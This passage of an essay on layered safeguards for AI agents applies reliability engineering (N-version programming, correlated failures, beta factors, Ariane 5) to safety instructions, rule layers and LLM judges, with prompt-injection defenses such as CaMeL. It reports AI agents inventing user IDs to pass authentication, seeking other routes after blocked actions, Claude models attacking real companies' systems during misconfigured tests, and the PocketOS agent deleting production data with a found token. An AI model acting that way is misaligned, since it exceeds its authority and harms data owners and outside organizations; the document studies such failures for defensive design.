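Most of the enforceable rules (all but five) needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

Most of the 33 left over were of four kinds. Some concerned tone, such as staying neutral. Some told the agent not to make up information, and others told it to collect details in a set order. The rest relied on common sense, such as a rule against offering compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it". The researchers point out that code could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". But that check would turn away a customer who asks to be paid for a ruined weekend.

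The 74% figure counts requirements without weighing how bad a violation would be, so it is not the share of harms that code can prevent. It also comes from assistants with narrow jobs and few tools. Of the 80 agent-safety benchmarks the researchers reviewed, only seven stated requirements that anyone could verify. Of the 55 for general-purpose agents, a class that includes coding agents and OpenClaw, only one did, and its requirements applied only to particular tasks. The researchers call the 74% a conservative lower bound, since someone may find better mechanisms. That seems fair for an airline assistant, but there is little reason to extend it to an agent with a command line.

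Some of the 93 also depend on information the model supplies. In the airline test, the guarded cancellation tool requires the agent to supply a user ID, which code compares with the ticket owner's ID. If the agent enters the owner's ID instead of the customer's, the comparison succeeds and the wrong person cancels the ticket. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes models that got past authentication checks by inventing user identifiers. The developer can prevent this by taking the ID from the customer's login.

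### Limiting actions by construction

A system can also be designed so that certain actions can't arise at all. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, does this to defend against prompt injection. A privileged model writes the plan, and a separate, quarantined model processes untrusted text such as web pages and emails. That text can supply values for the plan, such as a date, but can't add steps to it.

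*L3M* (2026) builds a similar separation. In its example, an agent that sorts bug reports needs to know whether a web page describes a fault in a certain component. A program passes the page to a fresh model that has no project files or network access, and the program accepts only one of three fixed words in reply. A malicious page that takes over this model can change only which word comes back, so its influence is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The protection is lost if the main agent also opens the page.

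Designs of this type can go beyond Schneider's limit, which applies to monitors that watch a single run. A compiler examines a program before it starts and can analyze everything the program might do. *LACUNA* (2026) and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) both use a compiler to check the code an agent writes, including where secret data may flow. *Tracking Capabilities* assumes that the model may be working for an attacker.

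The guarantees are strong but narrow. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a design that fixes the agent's whole program before the agent reads any website data. As the paper acknowledges, this excludes tasks such as finding an email from one's boss and doing whatever it says, since the steps are in the email. The design also lets untrusted data fill in values and choose between branches planned in advance, so a planted web page could still supply a false price or account number.

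These designs also do little about honest mistakes, which matters more for premise 1. In the running example, a trusted developer made the request and no attacker was involved. CaMeL's privileged model could confuse the two databases and write a plan that empties the live one. Separating the model from untrusted text wouldn't prevent this, but withholding permission to empty the live database would. *LACUNA* points out that a subverted model can still do whatever its scope grants. The same is true of a mistaken model. Somebody has to choose that scope for each task, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that policies for agents often exist only in fuzzy natural language and can change as the work proceeds.

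### A check that might be perfect

Where the developer *can* withhold the permission, nuclear engineering offers a better argument for relying on the check than any measured miss rate. Britain's Sizewell B power station has two systems that can shut down its reactor. One contains about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine the reliability of the complex system with the probability that the simple one is perfect.

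Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. A *demand* is an occasion when the system has to act. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let pB be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails *and* B is imperfect. This is a cautious bound, since it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does.
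3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If pA is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A fails this time.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied: P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

Multiplying the failure rates is valid here because a difficult demand can't make a perfect channel fail. It would be wrong for two ordinary channels, since a difficult demand tends to defeat both.

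The bound assumes that either channel can prevent the harm alone, and that the engineers have correctly identified what counts as a failure. In practice they have only estimates of pA and pB, and a misunderstood requirement could make both channels fail. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both, which gives C + (1 − C) × pA × pB. With their illustrative values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for pA and 10⁻² for pB, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from C.

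Now let A be a model with its training and safety instruction, and let B be the agent's lack of any credential that can delete production data. Suppose the model attempts a wrongful deletion in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and there is a 1% chance that the arrangement has a hole, such as a more powerful credential in a file the agent can read. Leaving C aside, the probability of a wrongful deletion is at most 1 in 100,000 per task.

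This risk is spread very unevenly. If each task carried an independent risk of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one deletion in 10,000 tasks would be about 10%. With the possibly perfect check, the chance is at most about 1%, because deletions can happen only if the check has a hole. If it does, the company could suffer about ten deletions. The instruction is useful only if there is a hole. If attempts rose from 1 to 5 per 1,000 tasks without it, the bound on the risk would rise from 1 to 5 per 100,000 tasks, and all of the increase would fall on deployments with a hole. PocketOS was one of these, since its agent found a token that permitted the deletion.

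In the agent version, the developer should measure pA with the restriction in place, because an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another route. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes models doing this after a check blocked a direct violation. An LLM judge also can't serve as B. Any judge with a measured miss rate above zero is known to be imperfect, so its pB is 1. The bound then reduces to pA, and the judge does nothing to lower it. The same is true of a rule layer with known misses.

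Even a perfect check enforces only the rule its designers gave it. In 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays. The data were correct, because the aircraft was stalling and rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor worked correctly and that the fault was in what it was required to monitor.

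### Where premise 1 can hold

The premise is most plausible for harms that happen at a definite step, through routes the developer can list or close, and that a check can detect from facts the model doesn't supply. Examples are deleting data through a read-only login, spending above a cap, writing to an address outside an approved list, and cancelling another customer's ticket. For these, a developer can make a serious case that the check covers the harm, and sometimes that the check might be perfect.

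The premise that an external check can be perfect fails for harms of omission and for leaks that appear only across several runs. It also fails when only the owner knows the deciding fact, unless the developer changes the rule or has the agent ask. Harms that depend on the meaning of a text are an intermediate case, because an LLM judge can catch some of them but can't be perfect. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars. They would like to surround AI with simple guards that engineers fully understand, but a guard often needs AI to perceive the other vehicles. They conclude that developers need both external guards and work on the AI itself.

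One instruction can cover harms of several of these types. A model told never to delete production data may also be less likely to blank every customer's address. A login that can update records but not delete them would allow that change. To rely on premise 1, a developer therefore has to show that it holds for each harm the instruction prevents, including harms that the instruction doesn't mention.

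## Why separately built safeguards miss the same cases

A check that covers a harm will usually still miss some instances of it. Premise 2 of the argument for removing the instruction is that the instruction would have failed to prevent those same instances. People who believe that two layers are far safer than one tend to assume nearly the opposite, that the layers fail independently and their miss rates can be multiplied. In the 1980s, software engineers argued at length, and sometimes bitterly, over a similar assumption about programs that separate teams had written to do the same job.

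### Statistical independence

Two events are *statistically independent* if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose an instruction and a check each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, the check also misses 10% of the cases that got past the instruction. If it misses 40% of those cases, the misses are dependent, whether or not anyone knows the cause.

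People also call two safeguards independent because they were built by separate teams, come from different vendors, or work by different mechanisms, as a pattern-matching rule and a language model do. A buyer can confirm any of these by reading a contract or a design document. Statistical independence, however, depends on which cases the safeguards miss, so somebody has to test for it. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the hope that different ways of working will lead to different programs and that those programs will fail on different inputs, but either step can fail to happen.

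Official definitions of independence often consider only how organizations are separated. Ghanem (2026) notes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that the engineering standard IEEE 1012 defines independent verification by technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Two companies could meet all three conditions and still license the same language model.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

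The argument in the 1980s was about *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write the same program, computers run all the versions, and the system uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, a majority will hardly ever be wrong at once. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson statistically tested whether versions fail independently.

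Students wrote 27 programs from a single specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program, part of an anti-missile system, had to read a set of radar points, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set would not filter the same faults out of all of them. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

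Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They actually did so on 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

Premise 2 is almost true of one pair of programs. Program 25, from Irvine, failed on 97 of a million cases, and program 3, from Virginia, failed on 94 of those 97. If the two programs had failed independently, a shared failure would have occurred about once in every five such experiments. If they had been safeguards, adding program 3 to program 25 would have prevented only three failures in a million cases. Yet the correlation φ for this pair is only about 0.2, because program 3 also failed on about 2,200 other cases.

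About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, some conditions required a program to recognize when three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 cases were among the 231. The students had not copied each other, but when the researchers asked them which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, their answers were strikingly similar.

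### The critics and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a founder of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They said that Knight and Leveson's programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a problem with a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also said that their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, had produced different results.

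Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The 200 cases were used only to decide which programs entered the experiment, since the students had already tested their own work. Their programs failed less often than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates. The specification was short because it did not say how to solve the problem. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which presumably made its programs more alike.

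Knight and Leveson's most important reply to their critics was that the UCLA experiment had never tested whether programs fail independently. The UCLA researchers had counted identical faults and found few. But programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson had seen this happen with faults in unrelated parts of the code. Likewise, an instruction and a check can miss the same case without sharing a flaw. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from another project, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

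The reply is convincing, partly because it defends a modest claim. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that failures were not independent for this one problem, and that reliability estimates which assume independence may be too optimistic. Using extra versions still helped a great deal. A majority vote among three of their programs failed on about 40 cases in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about 1.

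AI agents have now repeated the exercise. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 language models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entrance test, and 27 of those programs never failed in a million cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them.

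Programs from different agent systems often failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 87 of the 158 pairs in which the two programs came from different systems and both failed at least once. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share, but it was very effective against unusual mistakes. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times.

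### Some cases are harder than others

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), published a year before the 27-program paper, explains that programs might fail on the same inputs even if they were written separately, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. The same mathematics applies to safeguards.

1. Let θ be the *difficulty* of a case, meaning the probability that a safeguard built in a certain way will miss it. A blatant case might have a θ of 0.01 and a subtle one 0.5.
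2. Take two safeguards built separately in this way. On any one case, the probability that both miss it is θ × θ. If someone already knows which case it is, learning that the first safeguard missed it reveals nothing about the second.
3. The joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all the cases that arise, written E[θ²].
4. Each safeguard's own miss rate is E[θ], so multiplying the two miss rates gives E[θ]². The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by an amount called the variance. Therefore:

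joint miss rate = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. So if difficulty varies, two safeguards that are independent on each case are still dependent across the whole mixture of cases.

Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful cases, 900 are easy, with a θ of 0.01, and 100 are hard, with a θ of 0.5.

| | Easy cases (900) | Hard cases (100) | All 1,000 |
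|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by one given safeguard | 9 | 50 | 59 (5.9%) |
| Missed by both | 0.09 | 25 | about 25 (2.5%) |
| Missed by both, if misses were independent | | | about 3.5 (0.35%) |

The true joint miss rate is seven times the product of the two separate miss rates, and nearly all of it comes from the hard cases. If one safeguard misses a case, the probability that the case is hard rises from 10% to 50 out of 59, or 85%. The probability that the other safeguard misses it too therefore rises from 5.9% to about 42%.

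A third safeguard of the same kind would reduce the joint miss rate only to about 1.25%, compared with 0.02% if the safeguards failed independently. Once the easy cases have been caught, each added safeguard only halves the remaining misses.

This result shows that multiplying miss rates underestimates how often both safeguards miss the same case, but it doesn't establish premise 2. In the example, the second safeguard still stops 58% of the cases that the first one misses. The correlation φ is 0.39, close to Yang's median for pairs of LLM judges. Premise 2 would hold exactly between two safeguards of this kind only if every case had a θ of either 0 or 1, meaning that such safeguards always catch it or always miss it. If some cases have a θ between 0 and 1, the second safeguard can catch some of those that the first one misses.

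The formula describes the average pair of programs. As Eckhardt and Lee point out, two particular programs could happen to fail on entirely different inputs, even when all inputs are equally difficult. The theory only gives a reason not to expect independence, so a developer with a particular instruction and check has to measure how those two behave together.

### Safeguards that work differently

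Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs came out of the same kind of process, so that what was hard for one was equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If safeguard A has difficulty θA on a case and safeguard B has difficulty θB, the same steps lead to:

joint miss rate = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

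The *covariance* is positive if cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, zero if there is no tendency either way, and negative if A's hard cases tend to be easy for B. If it is negative, A and B miss the same case less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Varying which cases are hard for safeguard B shows how much this can matter. Safeguard A stays as it was in the example, with 10% of cases hard and the rest easy. B, like A, misses 5.9% of cases overall.

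| Cases that B finds hard | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| The same 10% as A | 2.5% |
| Half of A's hard cases, and as many others | 1.3% |
| None in particular (θB is 0.059 throughout) | 0.35% |
| A different 10% | 0.1% |

B performs equally well by itself in every row, but the joint miss rate varies by a factor of more than 20. A customer can't tell which row will apply to them from a vendor's report that a guardrail stops 94% of attacks.

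Sometimes the faults that one method tends to miss are ones that another tends to catch, which is called negative covariance. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code, and 36 ran tests. In the second program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another.

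For that program, a pair of one reader and one tester would miss 17.9% of the faults, compared with 21.7% if their misses were independent. Two readers would miss 25.3%, and two testers 32.9%. In the first program, the covariance was slightly positive, and a mixed pair would miss 19.9%, compared with 19.4% under independence, but this was still better than two readers or two testers. The researchers calculated these figures from the share of students who missed each fault rather than by observing pairs, and eight faults per program is a small sample.

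The study also shows that if using method A twice works exactly as well as using method B twice, then using one of each works better than either, provided the methods differ at all in which cases are hard for them. If B is much weaker than A, using A twice may be better, however different B is.

Different mechanisms are therefore a reason to hope for low covariance, but they don't guarantee it. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about safety systems that use different sensors and physical principles. This variety protects against broken sensors, but designers may still find the same situations hard to program for.

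### Whether language models find the same cases hard

Two safeguards based on language models are more likely to fail together if the models make the same mistakes. In 2025 Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. When two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*. Models that picked at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. Errors were most correlated among the largest and most accurate models, and were correlated even between models with different architectures and providers.

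The 60% figure measures how often the models give the same wrong answer when both err. It doesn't measure how often both err, which the joint miss rate depends on. If two safeguards both allow a deletion, the deletion goes through whether or not they erred for the same reason. Giving the same wrong answer is better read as a sign that the models have learned similar misconceptions.

Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much models agree in their mistakes, adjusting for chance because two highly accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. According to Ghanem, they found that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models become more capable, and argued that this undermines the use of models to oversee other models. If the trend continues, a developer who upgrades both the agent and its LLM judge might lower each one's miss rate while raising the correlation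 between their misses.

The most detailed evidence comes from code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests. For each remaining pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected if each program's failures had fallen at random among the tests. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, rising to 71.8% on edge cases such as inputs of the largest permitted size.

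As a result, a majority vote among five programs was fully correct 91% of the time, compared with 88% for a single program. This gain was 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%.

These excess failures don't by themselves show that the models share a peculiar blind spot. The researchers' baseline treats all tests of a given type as equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee's formula implies an excess whenever they aren't. The comparison between pairs is more informative. On a scale where 0 means independence and the average pair scored 2.04, two programs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than two from different models. On edge cases the gap was 0.78. Using different models therefore helps somewhat, but most of the overlap remains. (The edge-case scores may be higher partly because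 there were about twice as many edge-case tests, and such scores grow with the number of tests.)

Programs written under different prompts shared nearly as many failures as programs written under the same prompt, even though one of the three prompts asked for unconventional solutions. This should worry a developer who plans to use the same model as both the agent and, with a different prompt, its judge. However, judging a command is a different task from writing a program, so the result may not fully apply.

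### An instruction with a rule layer

For a safety instruction, the difficulty of a case has a concrete meaning. If a developer gives the agent the same task 100 times and it proposes the harmful command in 30 of the runs despite the instruction, θ is about 0.3. A rule layer is simpler, because it gives the same command the same verdict every time. For a given command its θ is either 0 or 1, and the joint miss rate becomes:

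joint miss rate = share of cases the rules miss × instruction's miss rate *on those cases*

Suppose the rules miss 5% of harmful cases and the instruction misses 10% overall. If the instruction also misses 10% of the cases that get past the rules, both miss 0.5% of harmful cases. If it misses 60% of them, the joint miss rate is 3%, and if it misses 2%, the joint rate is 0.1%. Premise 2 holds only if the instruction misses close to 100% of the cases that get past the rules.

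The running example gives some reason to expect a low figure. When the agent mistakes the production database for the test copy, the instruction "Never delete production data" is little help, because the agent doesn't believe it is deleting production data. A rule that checks for the production server's address works regardless of what the agent believes. The instruction is more useful when the agent is about to shorten a retention period. A list of forbidden commands may well omit that setting, but a model that understands what it does can recognize the change as a deletion. The two safeguards make up for each other's weaknesses, much as the students who read code and the students who tested it did.

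Both safeguards can miss a case because they lack the same information. For example, a script called "reset_env" might empty whichever database a configuration file points to. The rules can check only the script's name, and the model may have no more information than that unless it opens the file. A developer can also cause an overlap. One who never thought of retention periods as a way to delete data may leave them out of the rules and write an instruction too narrow to make the model consider them.

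### An instruction with an LLM judge

An LLM judge would probably misinterpret "reset_env" too, and it is likely to share other weaknesses with the agent. For example, a request to "clear out the old customer records" is ambiguous. If the agent's model interprets it as permission to empty the live table, a judge trained on much the same text may do the same. Ghanem argues that when a model is inclined to make a mistake in code, it is also inclined to judge that mistake correct, so a similar model reviewing the code is inclined to let it pass. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis for systems that the same kind of model builds, defends and tests, because nobody has yet measured all three roles together.

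The judge may also do better than this suggests, because some of an agent's mistakes come from its situation. After three hours of failed attempts, an agent that finds a powerful access token may use it. A judge that receives only the user's messages and the proposed command isn't influenced by those failures. Giving the two models different inputs may therefore reduce the number of cases both miss more than choosing models from different vendors.

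Ghanem proposes a test that suits this pair. The developer divides the rate at which the judge misses the agent's own harmful commands by the rate at which it misses harmful commands from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the judge is especially prone to miss this agent's mistakes. If the judge misses 30% of the agent's harmful commands and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3. But the unrelated commands have to be about as subtle as those that arise in real work. If someone writes them by hand and makes them too obvious, almost any judge will appear correlated with the agent.

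A high ratio would still not establish premise 2. Suppose the instruction prevents 90% of harmful commands, and the judge misses 30% of the remainder, three times its usual rate. The joint miss rate is then 3%, which is three times the rate expected if the two safeguards failed independently, but less than a third of the judge's usual 10%. To defend premise 2, a developer would have to collect the harmful commands that the judge misses when the agent has no instruction, rerun the same tasks with the instruction, and find that the agent still proposes nearly all of those commands.

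## Single faults that disable several safeguards

Rerunning those tasks shows a developer how the two safeguards perform only while both are working. Premise 3 is that the check rarely fails outright, or that when it does, the instruction fails too. If neither is true, the instruction is sometimes the only safeguard left, a benefit that comparing miss rates would not reveal.

### Outages and hard cases

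Suppose the company in the running example keeps its safety instruction and its list of forbidden commands in one configuration file. Somebody renames the folder, and the harness starts without the file, so the agent gets no safety instruction and the rule layer has no commands to block. A plain command to empty the live customer table now goes through, although either safeguard would have stopped it before the folder was renamed.

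This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one shared fault or event makes several safeguards fail. The shared difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model is different because a subtle case gets past two working safeguards, and both are still working when the next blatant command arrives. A common-cause failure leaves even blatant commands unchecked until someone notices. A developer who tests the stack while the safeguards are working won't find the problem, even with thousands of tasks.

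*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method for the Analysis* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) uses a US nuclear guide's distinction between a failure's cause and its *coupling mechanism*, which is whatever lets the cause affect several components. Here the cause is the renamed folder and the coupling mechanism is the shared file. A company can't prevent every mistake with a folder, but it can easily keep the instruction and the rules in separate places.

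### The beta factor

Engineers call each of several parallel safeguards a *channel*. One of the oldest ways to put a number on common-cause failures is the *beta-factor model*, which works like this for two channels:

1. Let Q be the probability that a given channel is out of action when it is needed.
2. Assume that a fraction β of those failures come from a shared cause that strikes every channel at once. The rest affect one channel only.
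3. Both channels are out if the shared cause has struck, which has probability β × Q, or if each has failed separately, which has probability ((1 − β) × Q)².
4. Adding the two gives:

probability that both are out = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If each channel fails with probability 0.01 and β is 0.1, the probability that both fail is about 0.0011, with 0.001 coming from the shared cause and 0.000081 from separate failures. If the channels failed independently, the probability would be 0.0001, so a β of 10% makes it about eleven times as likely that both fail.

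| Arrangement | All out, if independent | All out, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| Three channels | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |
| Two channels, each ten times as reliable | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

A third channel would add almost no protection here, because the shared cause would disable it along with the other two. Halving β would nearly halve the risk.

With the same figures, the instruction is also disabled on about 11% of the occasions when the check is disabled, and it is still in place on the other 89%. The second half of premise 3 requires the first percentage to be close to 100%, so β must be near 1.

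The difference matters even if premise 2 is true without exception. Suppose that in a million sessions an agent without the instruction would make 1,000 harmful proposals, and that the instruction prevents 80% of them whenever it is present. If the check is down in 2% of sessions, about 20 of the 1,000 proposals meet no check. If the instruction is still present in 90% of those outages, it prevents about 14 accidents, however well the check performs when it is running.

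The model assumes that the channels are identical and share a single failure rate, but an instruction and an external check are different kinds of safeguard with different failure rates. A developer would do better to ask directly what share of the check's outages would also remove the instruction.

### Where values of β come from

Engineers get β for hardware partly from operating experience. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects reports of pumps, valves and other parts that failed together at American plants, and analysts estimate β from the counts.

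The other is a checklist. In a draft of part 6 of its safety standard 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1997) awards points for precautions such as running the channels' signal cables separately, putting their electronics in separate cabinets, and having different people maintain them at different times. The total score determines β, which ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the logic of a control system and from 1% to 10% for its sensors and actuators. According to the draft, its tables rest on engineering judgement because no data were available to calibrate them. The 2010 edition has 37 questions, and Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, complain that it gives no basis for the points attached to each.

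Even then, the method applies only to hardware. The draft warns readers not to use it to calculate an overall failure rate that includes software, and the 2010 edition's method also covers hardware-related failures, according to Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-6:2010*. The method applies β to the rate at which parts fail at random. Software has no such rate because it does the same thing every time it meets the same conditions.

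Shorthill and colleagues wanted to estimate β, the fraction of a channel's failures that are shared with other channels, for software in nuclear control systems. They had very little data, so they adapted a scored table, gave more weight to diversity and human error, and allowed β to range from 0.001 to 0.999. If two channels each fail with probability 0.01, the probability that both fail is about 0.00011 at the bottom of that range and about 0.01 at the top. The second channel could therefore cut the risk about ninetyfold or barely reduce it, depending on how an expert fills in the table. They expect shared failures to dominate where redundant controllers run the same program.

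They also show that such scoring can be fragile. An older method calculates β by multiplying 19 scores, one for each kind of defense. If 18 of them are 0.99, meaning almost no protection, and the last is 0.1, β is 0.083, which suggests strong protection even though 18 of the 19 defenses do almost nothing.

Failure records for AI agents seem to be even sparser than the nuclear industry's, so any β quoted for a safety instruction and an LLM judge is a guess. The beta-factor model is still useful because it shows that once β exceeds a few percent, a developer gains more from finding the shared causes than from adding layers.

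### Two identical computers on Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It had two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement, one in use and one on standby. The inquiry board found that the two systems had identical hardware and software (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*). Both stopped almost simultaneously, and the rocket lost all guidance.

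Ariane 5's inertial reference software came nearly unchanged from Ariane 4. One of its routines served no purpose on the new rocket after lift-off, but engineers had left it running. It failed when it tried to convert a number too large for the new format. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error.

That rule makes sense if errors come from random hardware faults, because the standby unit can take over. Lions blames a culture in the Ariane program of considering only such faults. The fault was in the design, so the standby unit had it too, and the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working. The board thought the units could have continued with their best estimates instead. β is 1 for a fault like this, and a third copy would have shut down too.

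Ariane also shows how a single input that software can't handle can cause an outage. The software failed on one number, but neither unit could feasibly be restarted in flight, so neither could process any later input. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* attributes the loss to errors in specification and design.

Two LLM judges built from the same model and prompt are close to Ariane's arrangement. An instruction and a rule layer share no software, so any fault that disables both must have another source.

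### A test environment that was not sealed

In one case the fault came from a misunderstanding between two companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises in which Claude models had to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, built the environments. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. The machines were in fact connected to the internet, but neither company knew this.

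After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems. These figures don't give a failure rate, because Anthropic did not say how many of the runs it reviewed had an open connection.

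One false belief, that the environment was sealed, weakened several safeguards:

- Network isolation, the main external check, was missing, and nobody looked for the gap because everybody thought it was closed.
- The models' own judgment worked from a false statement. A model that is willing to attack practice targets, and refuses to attack real ones, has to know which it is dealing with.
- Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. As it acknowledges, that is safe only if the environment is contained.

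The models still had their safety training, and they responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, eventually recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but it did not stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. The third, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped on its own, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

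Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison, so they can't establish that newer models behave better. The models also faced different scenarios. But one clear exception is informative for premise 3, because the in-model safeguard ended one of the attacks even though the isolation had failed and the prompt was misleading. A shared cause can weaken a safeguard without disabling it, which the beta-factor model can't represent.

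The false statement explains why a model would mistake a real company for a practice target, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognizing the mistake. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. A month later, ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quoted it as blaming operational security along with "two alignment issues", one of them motivated reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose.

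Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. This would have protected against the misconfiguration even though the prompt's author didn't know about it. Telling a model "You have no internet access" is dangerous if the network isn't actually sealed, but an instruction like "Attack only the machines on this list" is safe either way.

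The fault also lasted a long time. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, found in transcripts that the July search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the same outside partner and a misconfiguration that again left internet access open. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It said its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it has since added a misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution to those tests.

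### What failed together at PocketOS

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes the company's data deletion of April 24, 2026. In this account, the faults that disabled several safeguards at once were mostly outside the model. It is fuller than the usual account, which focuses on the agent ignoring its instructions.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it tried to fix its credential problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database. The agent used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete production data.

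Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab writes that Railway offered narrower tokens but that its setup process did not make the choice obvious, while Crane says the tokens could not be restricted. Both agree that a single request deleted the volume immediately, with no confirmation.

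| Protection | What it depended on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of staging from production | A credential valid only for staging | The token worked for both |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | Use of Railway's dashboard | The agent's request went through an older route with no delay |
| Volume backups | The same volume as the data | They disappeared along with it |
| Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own rules | One model reading one prompt | The agent followed neither, by its own account |
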